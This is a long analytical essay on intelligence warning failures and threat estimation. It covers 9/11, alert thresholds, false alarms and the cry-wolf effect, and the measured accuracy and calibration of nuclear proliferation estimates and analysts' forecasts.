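The agencies were alarmed about al-Qaeda in general, but they presumed that it would strike abroad, which offered reassurance about the United States. Suppose officials had put the chance of a major attack within months at 80 per cent, and the chance that such an attack would be in the United States at one in ten. The chance of a major attack at home would still have been 8 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Grabo thought would have been enough to disperse the fleet at Pearl Harbor. Nobody is known to have made such a calculation. The agencies warned of the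 general danger and much of the government failed to respond, but the agencies gave no adequate warning that foreigners might enter the country to attack it. Like Betts, Dahl does not separate the two failures, because a surprise does the same harm whether or not the analysts were right.

### A failure of imagination?

The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. By imagination it meant a fairly routine kind of analysis rather than flashes of insight. After Pearl Harbor, American analysts had developed methods for avoiding surprise. They would work out how an enemy might attack, choose indicators, collect intelligence on them, and prepare defences. The Commission concluded that these methods "were not really tried" before 11 September, rather than that they failed. The Counterterrorist Center never applied them to aircraft used as weapons. If it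 had, the Commission believed, it would soon have seen that al-Qaeda needed suicide attackers who could fly large jets. Flight training would then have become an indicator, and officials would have had a reason to look for cases like Moussaoui's.

This argument about the method is persuasive, but hindsight makes the choice of scenario look easier than it was. Analysts did apply the method to chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism, which seemed more catastrophic. To be ready for 11 September, they would also have had to pick hijacked airliners out of a long list of possible weapons.

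The CIA's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reached most of the same conclusions. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found no "silver bullet" that would have enabled the agencies to predict or prevent the attacks. But it put more weight on management, and some of its findings differ from the Commission's:

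- The Commission concluded that the CIA had not told the FBI about Mihdhar's visa in January 2000. The inspector general's team found a CIA cable reporting that someone had passed on the information, and could not confirm whether this was true.
- Between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six CIA cables about the two men's travels. Secrecy alone therefore cannot explain why the agency did not act.
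- The Commission wrote that the Counterterrorist Center had escaped the budget cuts made elsewhere in the CIA. The inspector general found that although total counterterrorism funding rose, managers moved money from the Center's basic budget to other purposes, and the Center did not spend all that remained.

The CIA was partly responsible for the failure to act. Its inspector general credited Tenet with warning forcefully about al-Qaeda. In December 1998 Tenet had written "We are at war" in a memorandum and demanded that the agencies spare no resources. But no comprehensive plan followed, and in the five years before the attacks he never used his powers to shift money or staff from other agencies into programmes against al-Qaeda.

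VOA reported that the Commission had been careful not to blame individuals, but the inspector general recommended that an outside board review the performance of Tenet and other managers. Two later CIA directors, Porter Goss and Michael Hayden, rejected that recommendation, according to The Washington Times (2007). VICE's *Blind Spots and Inefficiencies* reports that Tenet disputed the findings in two scathing memos.

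### What stopped other plots?

In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010 to find out what prevents attacks. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped 128 of them, including 89 domestic plots. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped to stop about three-quarters of the domestic plots (66 of the 89). In one case, a shop worker called the police after customers asked him to copy a video of themselves firing weapons and chanting. Intercepted communications helped in only 11 of the 89. As in his work on Pearl Harbor, Dahl concludes that precise tactical intelligence matters more than imaginative analysis.

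The figures cannot fully support this because they cover only plots that failed. Dahl acknowledges that informants may have been just as common in investigations of plots that succeeded. Some of the cases he counts as intelligence successes may also have been false alarms. One involved six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. The FBI arrested them in 2002, when fear of terrorism sometimes exceeded the danger, but they were not planning an attack.

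Dahl's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (Belfer Center, 2008) compares two plots in New York. In February 1993 Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later, the same police and intelligence agencies that had failed to stop them used an informant inside a second plot to prevent the bombing of the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels. Dahl explains that the first attack made investigators look for similar groups and made senior officials listen to what they found.

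That explanation leaves more room for strategic warning than his conclusion suggests, because general concern came first and encouraged the search for tactical detail. But it took a bombing to create that concern, just as arrests had made the threat vivid before the millennium. Nothing comparable happened in the United States in the summer of 2001, and the 9/11 Commission found little evidence that the alarm in Washington had reached FBI agents outside New York.

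Some institutions may also act on general warnings more readily than others. In a review of Dahl's 2013 book, the retired Air Force colonel Jamie Sculerati points out that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while law enforcement officials need evidence that will stand up in court and often set aside information that won't. In June 2001 the Navy sent its ships to sea without knowing where al-Qaeda would strike. Two months later the FBI's lawyers declined to apply for a warrant to search Moussaoui's computer because agents had not tied him closely enough to a foreign terrorist group.

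## Why not simply assume the worst?

In June 2001 the US Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain because of threats with no named target. The precaution did little harm, and an agency that treated every plausible danger this way would rarely miss one. Many critics think agencies already do this, and that it is a mistake. Mueller (2005) argues in *Simplicity and Spook* that people have commonly exaggerated foreign threats since at least 1945, and that an overreaction to terrorism can do damage that the terrorists could not do on their own.

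### Overestimates as insurance

Intelligence agencies and their analysts have several reasons to overstate threats. A missed threat can kill thousands of people, while most false alarms cost only money. A miss can also end careers, as it did for the officers whose removal the Agranat Commission called for. Threats help agencies defend their budgets. And an analyst who cannot tell whether an enemy has 50 missiles or 500 may think it safer to report the higher number.

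According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, nobody during the Cold War directly asked whether American policy should deal with the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to policymakers, but intelligence estimators sometimes made it for them by leaning toward the "most plausible worst-case threat". They thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean paying for too much insurance. In December 1950 they warned that Moscow might already have decided on general war, and it was January 1952 before they judged a deliberate Soviet attack that year unlikely.

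Some of their later estimates of Soviet weapons were far too high:

| Soviet weapon | American estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800, projected in 1955–57 | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| Refuelling tankers | 850 by 1959, estimated in 1954 | No more than about 70 |
| Intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 by mid-1961, estimated in December 1957 | 4 |

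Garthoff blames the missile error on poor information and on assumptions that tended toward the worst case. The estimators were unsure how well Soviet missile tests had gone, how many missiles the factories could build, and whether Soviet leaders wanted to build as many as possible. If an analyst makes a cautious assumption about each, and each has an independent 1-in-10 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 1 in 1,000. A policymaker who sees only the final number cannot tell how much caution it already includes, and may add more.

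Deliberate hedging doesn't explain all the overestimates. A cautious estimator can give a range with a high upper end, and the true figure should still fall inside it. But from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest figure in each year's range for Soviet missile warheads was above the real number, so those estimators probably believed the threat was larger than it was. The agencies did not always assume the worst, however. They underestimated Soviet medium bombers from 1954 to 1957, while overestimating heavy bombers for most of that period.

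### Why leaders and agencies inflate threats

*American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. It divides explanations for it into realist, psychological, constructivist and domestic political theories.

Realists, who study how states seek security with no authority above them, think most apparent threat inflation is a response to uncertainty. Leaders cannot know what other states intend, so it is reasonable for them to consider the worst case, and their caution looks like exaggeration only in hindsight. Realists often excuse some "spinning" of threats to win public support. They think better intelligence can reduce overestimates but not eliminate them.

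Psychological theorists think this leaves too much unexplained. People interpret new facts to fit what they already believe. They also tend to see a rival's arms purchases as proof of a hostile character and their own as a response to circumstances. Leaders who seem self-serving may sincerely believe they are acting for the nation. Constructivists look instead to a country's history, identity and values, which shape what its leaders see as threatening and what arguments its public accepts.

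Some theorists look to domestic politics and ask who gains from fear. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that the benefits of an ambitious foreign policy are concentrated in security organisations, while each taxpayer pays only a small part of the cost and has little reason to study the threat. Most information about foreign dangers also comes from the government or from analysts tied to it. Officials can exaggerate without lying by describing a disaster and leaving out its probability, like someone who warns beginners on a gentle slope in New Hampshire about avalanches in the Canadian Rockies. Leaders sometimes exaggerate deliberately. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, urged his staff to "keep elevating the threat" when public support for the Iraq War and the campaign against terrorism was weak.

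The dispute over Soviet missiles gives some support to both the realist and domestic political theories. The US Air Force, which had its own missiles to pay for, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest and most accurate. But the State Department's intelligence bureau had no missiles to buy, and its estimates were nearly as high as the Air Force's. Satellite photographs ended the scare in 1961, as one would expect if uncertainty had contributed to it.

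None of these theories shows that agencies must lean toward alarm. In 1973 Israeli analysts also made new facts fit an old belief, and so failed to foresee the attack. *Alarums and Excursions* itself implies that governments will neglect some dangers. If the cost of a precaution falls on a few organised groups and its benefits are spread across the public, officials may do very little. That may help explain the weak airport security before 11 September 2001, since airlines would have borne much of the cost of stricter checks.

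Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, tries to separate inflation from what he calls "ordinary conservatism" in judging threats. Any of these would count as inflation:

- claims that disinterested experts would not consider plausible
- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with one another
- stricter standards for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence
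- circular arguments, such as inferring Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from the weapons

Kaufmann finds all four in the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq, and blames senior officials rather than the intelligence agencies. His best evidence concerns Saddam Hussein's intentions. Officials presented him as a madman who could not be deterred, although an American intelligence estimate from October 2002 judged him unlikely to start an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction. Kaufmann is less convincing when he says the errors did not come from the agencies, because they were also wrong about Iraq's weapons.

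### The probability that justifies an alert

Even an agency with perfectly accurate beliefs should raise many false alarms if a miss would be costly enough. The alert threshold used in the Pearl Harbor model comes from comparing two costs. Suppose an alert costs C whether or not an attack comes, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the probability of attack is p, staying quiet costs p × L on average. An alert therefore pays when:

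**p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L**

If an alert costs 2 (C) and the attack it would prevent costs 100 (L), the agency should alert whenever the probability of attack is above 2 per cent. At exactly 2 per cent, 50 alerts cost 100 in total and prevent, on average, one attack that would have cost 100, so the agency breaks even. Just above 2 per cent, it gains by alerting even though about 49 of every 50 alerts will be false.

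A record full of false alarms can still show that an agency overestimates danger, if its threshold for issuing alerts is known. Suppose an agency issues an alert only when it thinks the chance of a real threat is at least 2 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, no more than 98 per cent of its alerts should prove false over a long period. If more do, the agency is overestimating the danger or using a lower threshold. More than 99 per cent of the American detection system's alerts up to the first Soviet atomic test were false, but its threshold was rightly low because checking alerts cost little.

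The same arithmetic weakens the argument that blame makes analysts alarmist. In the example, a false alarm wastes 2, while a miss loses 98 more than an alert would have, so a miss is 49 times as bad. Suppose an analyst's superiors punish a miss ten times as severely as a false alarm. The analyst then minimises expected punishment by staying quiet until the probability passes 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. This analyst still warns too rarely, because a miss is punished only ten times as severely but is 49 times as bad. Blame for false alarms can also come first, as it did for Colonel Bratton before Pearl Harbor and for General Elazar in 1973.

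Some officials have wanted a very low threshold for acting. Designing Decisions' *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* describes a CIA briefing in November 2001 that told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists might have met Osama bin Laden. Cheney is known for the rule that the government should respond to a 1 per cent chance of such a danger as if it were a certainty. He was right that a 1 per cent chance can be enough to justify action, but his rule sets no sensible limit on how much. If the loss is 100, a 1 per cent risk justifies spending up to 1 to prevent it, while a certainty would justify spending up to 100. A 1 per cent risk might justify questioning the scientists, but probably not a war.

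When nobody can give a credible probability, the formula provides no answer. One alternative is the maximin rule, which selects the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* suggests that some risks from artificial intelligence may lack credible probabilities, and it sets out when the rule causes serious problems. Removing the worst case may be very costly or risky in itself, sacrifice large benefits, or create new risks that are just as uncertain. Invading Iraq removed any chance that Saddam Hussein would use nuclear weapons, but exposed the United States to a long insurgency that few officials had planned for.

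Where analysts can give a probability, they should report it and let policymakers decide what precautions to take. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* criticises methods that try to eliminate uncertainty instead of assessing it, because they can make estimates less accurate, clear and useful. An agency that reports a 3 per cent risk of attack lets a minister compare the cost of an alert with the loss it might prevent. If the agency wants the minister to act and therefore reports that an attack is likely, it has made the decision itself and hidden the reason.

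### Remedies that prepare the next failure

Grabo calls it "totally erroneous" to think that warning analysts should always assume the worst, because analysts who did so would lose all credibility. Betts went further in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, arguing that the usual remedies for intelligence failure either take up too much of leaders' time or create new problems while solving old ones.

Worst-case analysis leads to repeated alerts, which cost money, may provoke the adversary and are eventually ignored. The danger of provocation is hard to judge, because mobilising an army can deter an attack or prompt the other side to strike first. In the example, suppose an alert has a 1-in-100 chance of starting a war that would not otherwise have happened, with a loss of 100. The expected loss from the alert then rises from 2 to 3, and the threshold for issuing it rises from 2 to 3 per cent.

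Assuming the worst can also provoke an adversary slowly. Garthoff writes that American estimators almost never considered that Soviet weapons programmes might partly be a response to American ones. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies, and its alarm peaked in late 1983. When both sides assume the worst, each may mistake the other's precautions for preparations for war.

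Devil's advocacy has a different weakness. People can dismiss an official objector as just doing a job, as senior Israeli officers seem to have done before October 2023. Betts was also sceptical of giving every side of a debate equal influence, because that would strengthen wrong arguments along with right ones and leave leaders who are not experts to choose between them. Those leaders may not have time to read the arguments. Betts recalled that as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never managed to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work.

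Reorganisation often copies a system that has already failed elsewhere. American intelligence failed to predict the 1973 war even though, as Betts showed in a footnote, the United States already had equivalents of the reforms proposed in Israel afterwards, such as an intelligence adviser to the prime minister.

The lesson of one failure can also be wrong for the next. Before the 1973 war, people dismissed alarming reports because finished analysis contradicted them. Betts reports that in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers contributed to the intelligence failure by doing the opposite and paying more attention to the latest raw reports than to finished analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) takes a later example from Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence*. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be a Soviet spy, overseers called for tighter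 limits on who could see information about secret operations. After 11 September 2001, the main recommendation was to share information more widely.

Betts shows that remedies have side effects, but not that they are always as bad as the original problem. Even if failures are inevitable, they can become rarer. He seems to accept this, since his later book advises reformers to make small changes rather than radical ones.

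### When false alarms wear out their audience

The simple threshold depends on people responding to the fiftieth alert as readily as to the first. The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to take warnings less seriously after false alarms. Grabo considers it a real hazard even when the earlier warnings were sound. Hitler postponed his attack repeatedly, which made the Dutch and French sceptical of warnings, and neither alerted its forces for the German attack of 10 May 1940.

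*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds the loss of trust from false alarms to the standard cost calculation for weather warnings. In its model, a lower warning threshold produces more false alarms, so fewer people obey the warnings. Forecasters can make their warnings more valuable by accounting for this when they choose the threshold.

A simpler example shows why the best threshold rises. A country faces 110 crises in ten years. The chance of attack is 3 per cent in 100 of them and 30 per cent in the other ten, so the country can expect three attacks from each group. As before, an attack causes a loss of 100 and an alert causes a loss of 2. The last column of the table assumes that each false alarm lowers the response to later alerts by one percentage point, and that a weaker response prevents proportionately less of the loss.

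| Policy | Total cost if everyone always responds | Total cost if false alarms lower the response |
|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 600 | 600 |
| Alert in all 110 crises | 220 | About 530 |
| Alert only in the ten most dangerous | 320 | About 330 |

If everyone always responds, the country should alert in every crisis. But that policy produces about 104 false alarms, and people respond less as these accumulate. By the time of a typical attack, about half of the false alarms will have happened and only 48 per cent of people will still respond. It is then much better to stay quiet when the chance of attack is 3 per cent and save alerts for the most dangerous crises, even though about three attacks will come without warning.

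The formula can include the lost trust as a cost, D, which is the future harm done by one false alarm. An alert then pays when p × L is greater than C + (1 − p) × D, which gives:

**alert threshold = (C + D) ÷ (L + D)**

Suppose the country alerts only in the ten most dangerous crises, three of which are expected to end in an attack. If a false alarm at the start of the decade lowers the response to each attack by one percentage point, D is 3 and the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 5 ÷ 103, or about 4.9 per cent. Even then, about 19 of every 20 alerts at the threshold will be false.

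How far the threshold should rise depends on how quickly people lose trust. If each false alarm lowered the response by less than about a third of a percentage point, the country would still do better to alert in all 110 crises. The best evidence comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports on research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn into how false alarms affect people's willingness to take precautions. In American figures for 1986 to 2004, tornadoes caused more casualties in areas that had more false alarms, which suggests a large effect.

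*False alarms and close calls* questions whether false alarms make people less willing to respond. In 2003 about three in four American tornado warnings were false by the official measure, and the National Weather Service hoped only to reduce the share to 70 per cent by 2010. The paper argues that such figures misstate how many warnings are false. The number also matters less than what people see, because a family that watches a tornado pass two miles away has little reason to ignore the next warning. Intelligence agencies find it harder to keep the public's trust, because people may never learn that an enemy postponed or cancelled an attack.

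### Alerts cheap enough to repeat

The cry-wolf argument is strongest when an alert asks many people to do something expensive that they are free to refuse. Mobilising reservists is a good example, and Israel's costly alert in spring 1973 made the next one harder to order. It is weaker when a small professional team responds as part of its normal work. Checking alerts was the job of the laboratories that tested air samples in 1949, so they had no reason to ignore the 112th alert.

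An agency can often run a cheap check first and issue a full alert only if the check finds something. Suppose it faces 100 situations, each with a 1 per cent chance of attack. A full alert still costs 2 and an attack 100, so 1 per cent is below the threshold. Ignoring all the situations costs 100 on average, and a full alert in every one costs 200. Now suppose a check costs 0.2, always detects a real attack and wrongly flags one harmless situation in ten. The checks cost 20 and lead to about 11 full alerts, which cost another 22, for a total of about 42. The public hears about 11 alarms instead of 100, though about ten of them are false.

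Searching Zacarias Moussaoui's computer in August 2001 would have been a check of this kind, and so would switching on the listening devices in Egypt that Israeli intelligence left unused in 1973. Using a secret source can expose it. But in both cases officials acted as if they needed strong evidence before checking, when the purpose of checking was to provide that evidence.

Checking a warning before acting on it works only if there is still time to act afterward. In 1973 the warning that finally convinced Israel's leaders came too late for an orderly call-up of the reserves. A country that relies on reserves can keep enough regular troops on its borders to defend them until the reserves arrive. That costs money every day, but it doesn't depend on anyone believing the next warning.

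## Which way do errors lean when all judgements are counted?

How readily an agency should raise an alarm depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms, but only a count of all its judgements can show whether it overestimates or underestimates threats. American agencies have mostly left such counts to outsiders. Friedman (2014) writes that they had never systematically evaluated the accuracy of their estimates. They graded the methods behind their reports and investigated famous mistakes, but neither shows how often they were right.

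Most of the outsiders' counts concern nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The subject suits counting because governments have declassified many old estimates, and historians now know roughly which states tried to build a bomb and when. But two counts of this record reach opposite conclusions about which way the errors lean.

### Two counts of the nuclear record

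Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist, spent several years in government archives comparing how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He summarised the results for Good Authority, a political science website. American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and those of the two German services half the time. When the services were wrong, they usually underestimated a country's progress. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates, so Bollfrass regards the Iraqi false alarm of 2003 as a major exception.

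Even with such a lopsided ratio, the estimates as a whole may lean only very slightly towards underestimation. If 93 of every 100 estimates were right and the ten-to-one ratio held for the rest, about six would be underestimates and fewer than one would be an overestimate. Bollfrass also gives a single ratio for all the services, so the less accurate German services may account for much of the imbalance.

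Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount came to the opposite conclusion. Their conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006) covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reported on a 2010 version in which the United States had overestimated the programmes of nine of 16 countries. Montgomery and Mount's published article, *Misestimation* (2014), has 17 cases because Iraq appears twice.

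| Verdict on the American estimates | Cases |
|---|---|
| Too high (9) | Germany, France, India, South Africa, Argentina, Libya, North Korea, Iran, Iraq before 2003 |
| Too low (5) | Soviet Union, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq before 1991 |
| About right (3) | China, Pakistan, Brazil |

Montgomery and Mount still concluded that the agencies were biased toward overestimation. They attributed the errors largely to the influence of existing policy, an idea that Latham has tested on American estimates of the Soviet arsenal. But nine overestimates among 14 errors is weak evidence of bias, because a fair coin tossed 14 times comes up heads at least nine times in about one trial out of five.

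Some of the verdicts are also open to dispute. In 1959 the agencies judged that a French nuclear test would be possible by November. Montgomery and Mount call this an overestimate because France tested its bomb three months later, which is a strict standard for a judgement about what was possible. Koch reports that in 2010 Montgomery considered the American warnings about a North Korean uranium enrichment programme dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The visit makes the "overestimated" verdict on North Korea less secure, although it doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were right about the programme's size or timing.

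### Why the nuclear counts disagree

Montgomery and Mount give each case one verdict, while Bollfrass scores individual estimates. Suppose an agency wrongly predicts a bomb in countries A and B, once each, and reports twelve times that country C is further from a bomb than it really is. Counting by country gives two overestimates and one underestimate, while counting by estimate gives two overestimates and twelve underestimates.

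The studies also cover different cases. Montgomery and Mount studied only countries that pursued nuclear weapons, so they left out false alarms about countries that never did, which should make the agencies look less alarmist than they were. Bollfrass's sample probably includes many reports that a country was still doing nothing suspicious. Such reports are usually correct, which would help explain the high accuracy rate he found.

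The largest difference, though, is in what the analysts were judging. Schneider, in *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation*, examined all 12 American assessments of worldwide proliferation from 1957 to 1991 that the government had declassified by mid-2018. He compared how many states each assessment expected to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons with how many did so in the period it covered, usually ten years. Eight of the 12 were far too high, three were slightly too low, and in one the errors cancelled out. He notes that Bollfrass found a much better record partly because Bollfrass also scored how well agencies tracked past and current activity.

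An agency can underestimate how far a country's weapons programme has progressed and, at the same time, overestimate the chance that it will finish. While a state hides its early work, analysts are likely to think it has done less than it has. Once they discover the work, they are likely to expect the state to finish, but by Schneider's account only ten of the roughly 35 states that have set out toward nuclear weapons have acquired them.

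Taiwan shows how this affects the scores. Montgomery and Mount list it as an underestimate, but Schneider cites a 1974 estimate that Taiwan would probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s, which it did not do. Montgomery and Mount count Pakistan among the three cases the agencies got right, whereas Bollfrass says the agencies underestimated its progress. Their verdict on North Korea is also the opposite of Bollfrass's.

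The count of errors also depends on the definition of a nuclear weapon state. In 1964 and 1966 the agencies predicted that India would soon build the bomb, and India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, less than ten years after the first prediction. Schneider still counts both as overestimates, because India did not intend to deploy an arsenal. If the test were a nuclear explosion, the 1964 prediction would count as correct.

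Schneider attributes the overestimates to analysts inferring intention from capability. When they had no reliable information about what a government wanted, they relied on what they knew about its reactors and laboratories. The National Intelligence Council, which approves National Intelligence Estimates, concluded similarly in 1985 that earlier predictions had tended to follow "straight-line projections" of a country's recent technical progress, as if a country able to build a bomb would eventually choose to.

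This explanation fits the predictions about who would want a bomb better than it fits the Soviet case. American analysts in the 1940s were sure of Soviet intentions, but they were wrong about uranium. Schneider also concedes that outsiders can rarely see how analysts reached a judgement, because the government seldom releases the working papers.

Another objection is that the warnings may have prevented the outcome they predicted. If an alarming estimate led Washington to pressure a government, which then gave up its programme, the estimate would look too high even though it was right when issued. Schneider reports that allowing for this changed none of his results. That is some reassurance, although nobody can be sure what those governments would have done without that pressure.

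People outside the intelligence agencies were sometimes more alarmed than the analysts. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, a committee chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned President Johnson that if India and Japan responded by building their own bombs, the spread of nuclear weapons would probably be unstoppable. The agencies' estimate from the month of the test had firmly predicted only an Indian bomb. In a paper for the committee, the CIA wrongly judged that Israel had probably decided not to build nuclear weapons. Johnson's government acted on the committee's alarm, so a critic who judged the agencies by American policy in those years would wrongly conclude that their errors leaned towards alarm.

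### How the lean reversed after 1958

All three of Schneider's low estimates date from the 1960s, and a more detailed count supports the idea that something changed around then. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored 199 judgements about whether particular countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons, taken from American estimates written between 1957 and 1966. Miller used the same even-odds cut-off as Mandel and Barnes, and left out another 54 judgements because words like "could" and "might" made them impossible to score.

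The analysts were right in 156 of the 199 cases (78 per cent). Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives separate accuracy rates for predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons and predictions that it would not. Multiplying each rate by the number of predictions of that kind gives the four boxes of the warning table.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 14 | 43 |
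| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Correct reassurances | 7 | 92 |
| Misses | 4 | 13 |
| **Share correct** | **49%** | **87%** |

False alarms outnumbered misses by 18 to 4 in the 1950s estimates, but misses outnumbered false alarms by 13 to 8 in the 1960s. The analysts became much more accurate over the same period.

The analysts' false alarms fell sharply, while the share of real dangers they missed hardly changed. In 1957 and 1958 they raised false alarms in 18 of 25 harmless cases (72 per cent) and missed four of the 18 cases in which a country did want nuclear weapons (22 per cent). From 1960 to 1966 they raised false alarms in 8 of 100 harmless cases (8 per cent) and missed 13 of 56 real ones (23 per cent). They seem to have become better at distinguishing countries that wanted nuclear weapons from those that did not, since simply becoming more reluctant to predict proliferation should have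 made them miss more of the real cases.

Better information is a likely reason for the rise in accuracy. Schneider writes that internal reviewers of the 1958 estimate complained that American reporting on foreign political motives was too thin, and that the State Department then asked its embassies for more. Miller's figures fit this account. For countries that the agencies had singled out as intelligence targets in 1958, accuracy later rose by about 70 percentage points, after allowing for other differences between countries. For the rest it rose by about 14 points, which might be due to chance. New spy satellites are a less likely cause, because they mostly photographed other countries, and pictures of a reactor rarely show what a government means to do with it.

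The early lean toward alarm is statistically strong, since a fair coin tossed 22 times would come up heads 18 times or more in only about one trial out of 460. The later lean toward misses is weak, because 13 or more heads in 21 tosses happens in about one trial out of five. Even the early lean is less certain than its figure suggests, because the judgements weren't independent. The 1950s estimates wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each, so these countries account for at least 14 of the 18 false alarms. None of the seven was an American adversary, so their false alarms are hard to explain as exaggerated fear of an enemy.

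Miller checked the results against another scholar's list of which countries sought nuclear weapons and found much the same improvement, from 49 to 83 per cent. He also found that 89 per cent of the 1974 estimate's judgements were correct. Schneider, however, thinks that American estimates became alarmist again in the mid-1970s. They can both be right, because an estimate that is correct about most countries can still contain several errors in the same direction, and Schneider looks at the number of predicted nuclear states rather than the share of correct judgements. Miller did not score the 1982 and 1985 estimates because they looked five years ahead instead of ten.

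### Statements and threats

One set of tables in the appendix lists the probability that analysts attached to each statement and how often the statements were true, so the formula for lean applies. In 1957 and 1958 the mean forecast was about 78 per cent, but only 38 per cent of the statements were true, a gap of 40 percentage points. From 1960 to 1966 both figures were about 49 per cent, a gap of almost zero.

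These figures don't quite measure alarm, because some of the statements predicted restraint, for example that a country would not seek nuclear weapons. If one of those predictions was false, anyone who relied on it would have been caught off guard.

In the 1960–66 table, analysts wrongly affirmed 12 statements and wrongly doubted nine. By that count, they seem to have leaned slightly toward overestimation. But sorting the same 21 errors by what they implied about the threat gives eight false alarms and 13 misses, a lean toward underestimation.

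The same problem affects the best-known study of intelligence accuracy. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put 94 per cent of the forecasts on the correct side of even odds. The mean forecast differed from the actual frequency by about 0.6 of a percentage point, so the forecasts had almost no overall lean.

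The forecasts include both threats and reassurances, so that result can't show whether the analysts overestimated or underestimated threats. If an agency rated "the army will attack" ten points too high and "the ceasefire will hold" ten points too low, the errors would cancel out and the agency would appear balanced, even though both forecasts were alarmist.

The events in the Canadian study were also common. Mandel and Barnes report an outcome variance of 0.240. For yes-or-no events, variance equals the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so the base rate must have been about 40 or 60 per cent. Surprise attacks are far rarer. An analyst might be excellent at judging whether a president will win re-election but have had little practice at judging whether an attack will come across a quiet border.

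The study also excluded some forecasts. About a sixth of the unconditional forecasts had no number, and about a fifth of the numbered ones had outcomes too unclear to score. When Mandel and Barnes gave these cases middling values, overall accuracy remained good. But this test would not show whether the forecasts with unclear outcomes tended to overestimate or underestimate threats.

### Too little confidence

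Mandel and Barnes did find that the Canadian analysts were consistently underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 50 per cent. To match what happened, a typical forecast of 75 per cent should have been about 90, and one of 25 per cent should have been about 10. The problem was worse for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts grow cautious when they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers.

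Underconfidence has no direction overall, but it leads agencies to overstate unlikely threats and understate likely ones. Suppose an agency rates 100 possible attacks at 25 per cent and another 100 at 75 per cent, and that 10 attacks follow in the first group and 90 in the second. The mean forecast and the frequency of attacks are both 50 per cent, so the errors cancel out. But the agency has overstated the danger by 15 points in the first group and understated it by 15 points in the second. Most feared attacks are unlikely, so an underconfident agency would overstate danger more often than it understated it. Its warnings would still be too weak for the attacks most likely to happen.

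Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and found that the forecasts were highly accurate and underconfident, whether or not the analysts had put numbers on them. They also found that much of the accuracy disappears if readers interpret words such as "likely" for themselves. An agency with sound beliefs may therefore still leave its readers too calm or too worried. General Elazar's complaint about the phrase "slim chances" in 1973 is an example.

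It is unclear how far the Canadian results apply elsewhere. In a 2018 study, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by American intelligence analysts. According to Friedman's summary, the analysts were poorly calibrated overall, overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. With so few forecasts spread over several subjects, it would be hard to distinguish a real pattern from chance.

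### Too much confidence

Friedman's 2025 study found overconfidence, the opposite of the Canadian pattern. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries who were attending colleges for senior staff. They gave more than 63,000 estimates of the chance that statements about world affairs were true. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. When they said they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

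Most questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials did no better on questions about the future, or when they answered in words instead of numbers. About a third of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. But a two-minute explanation of how earlier groups had gone wrong noticeably improved the scores, mostly by making people more cautious.

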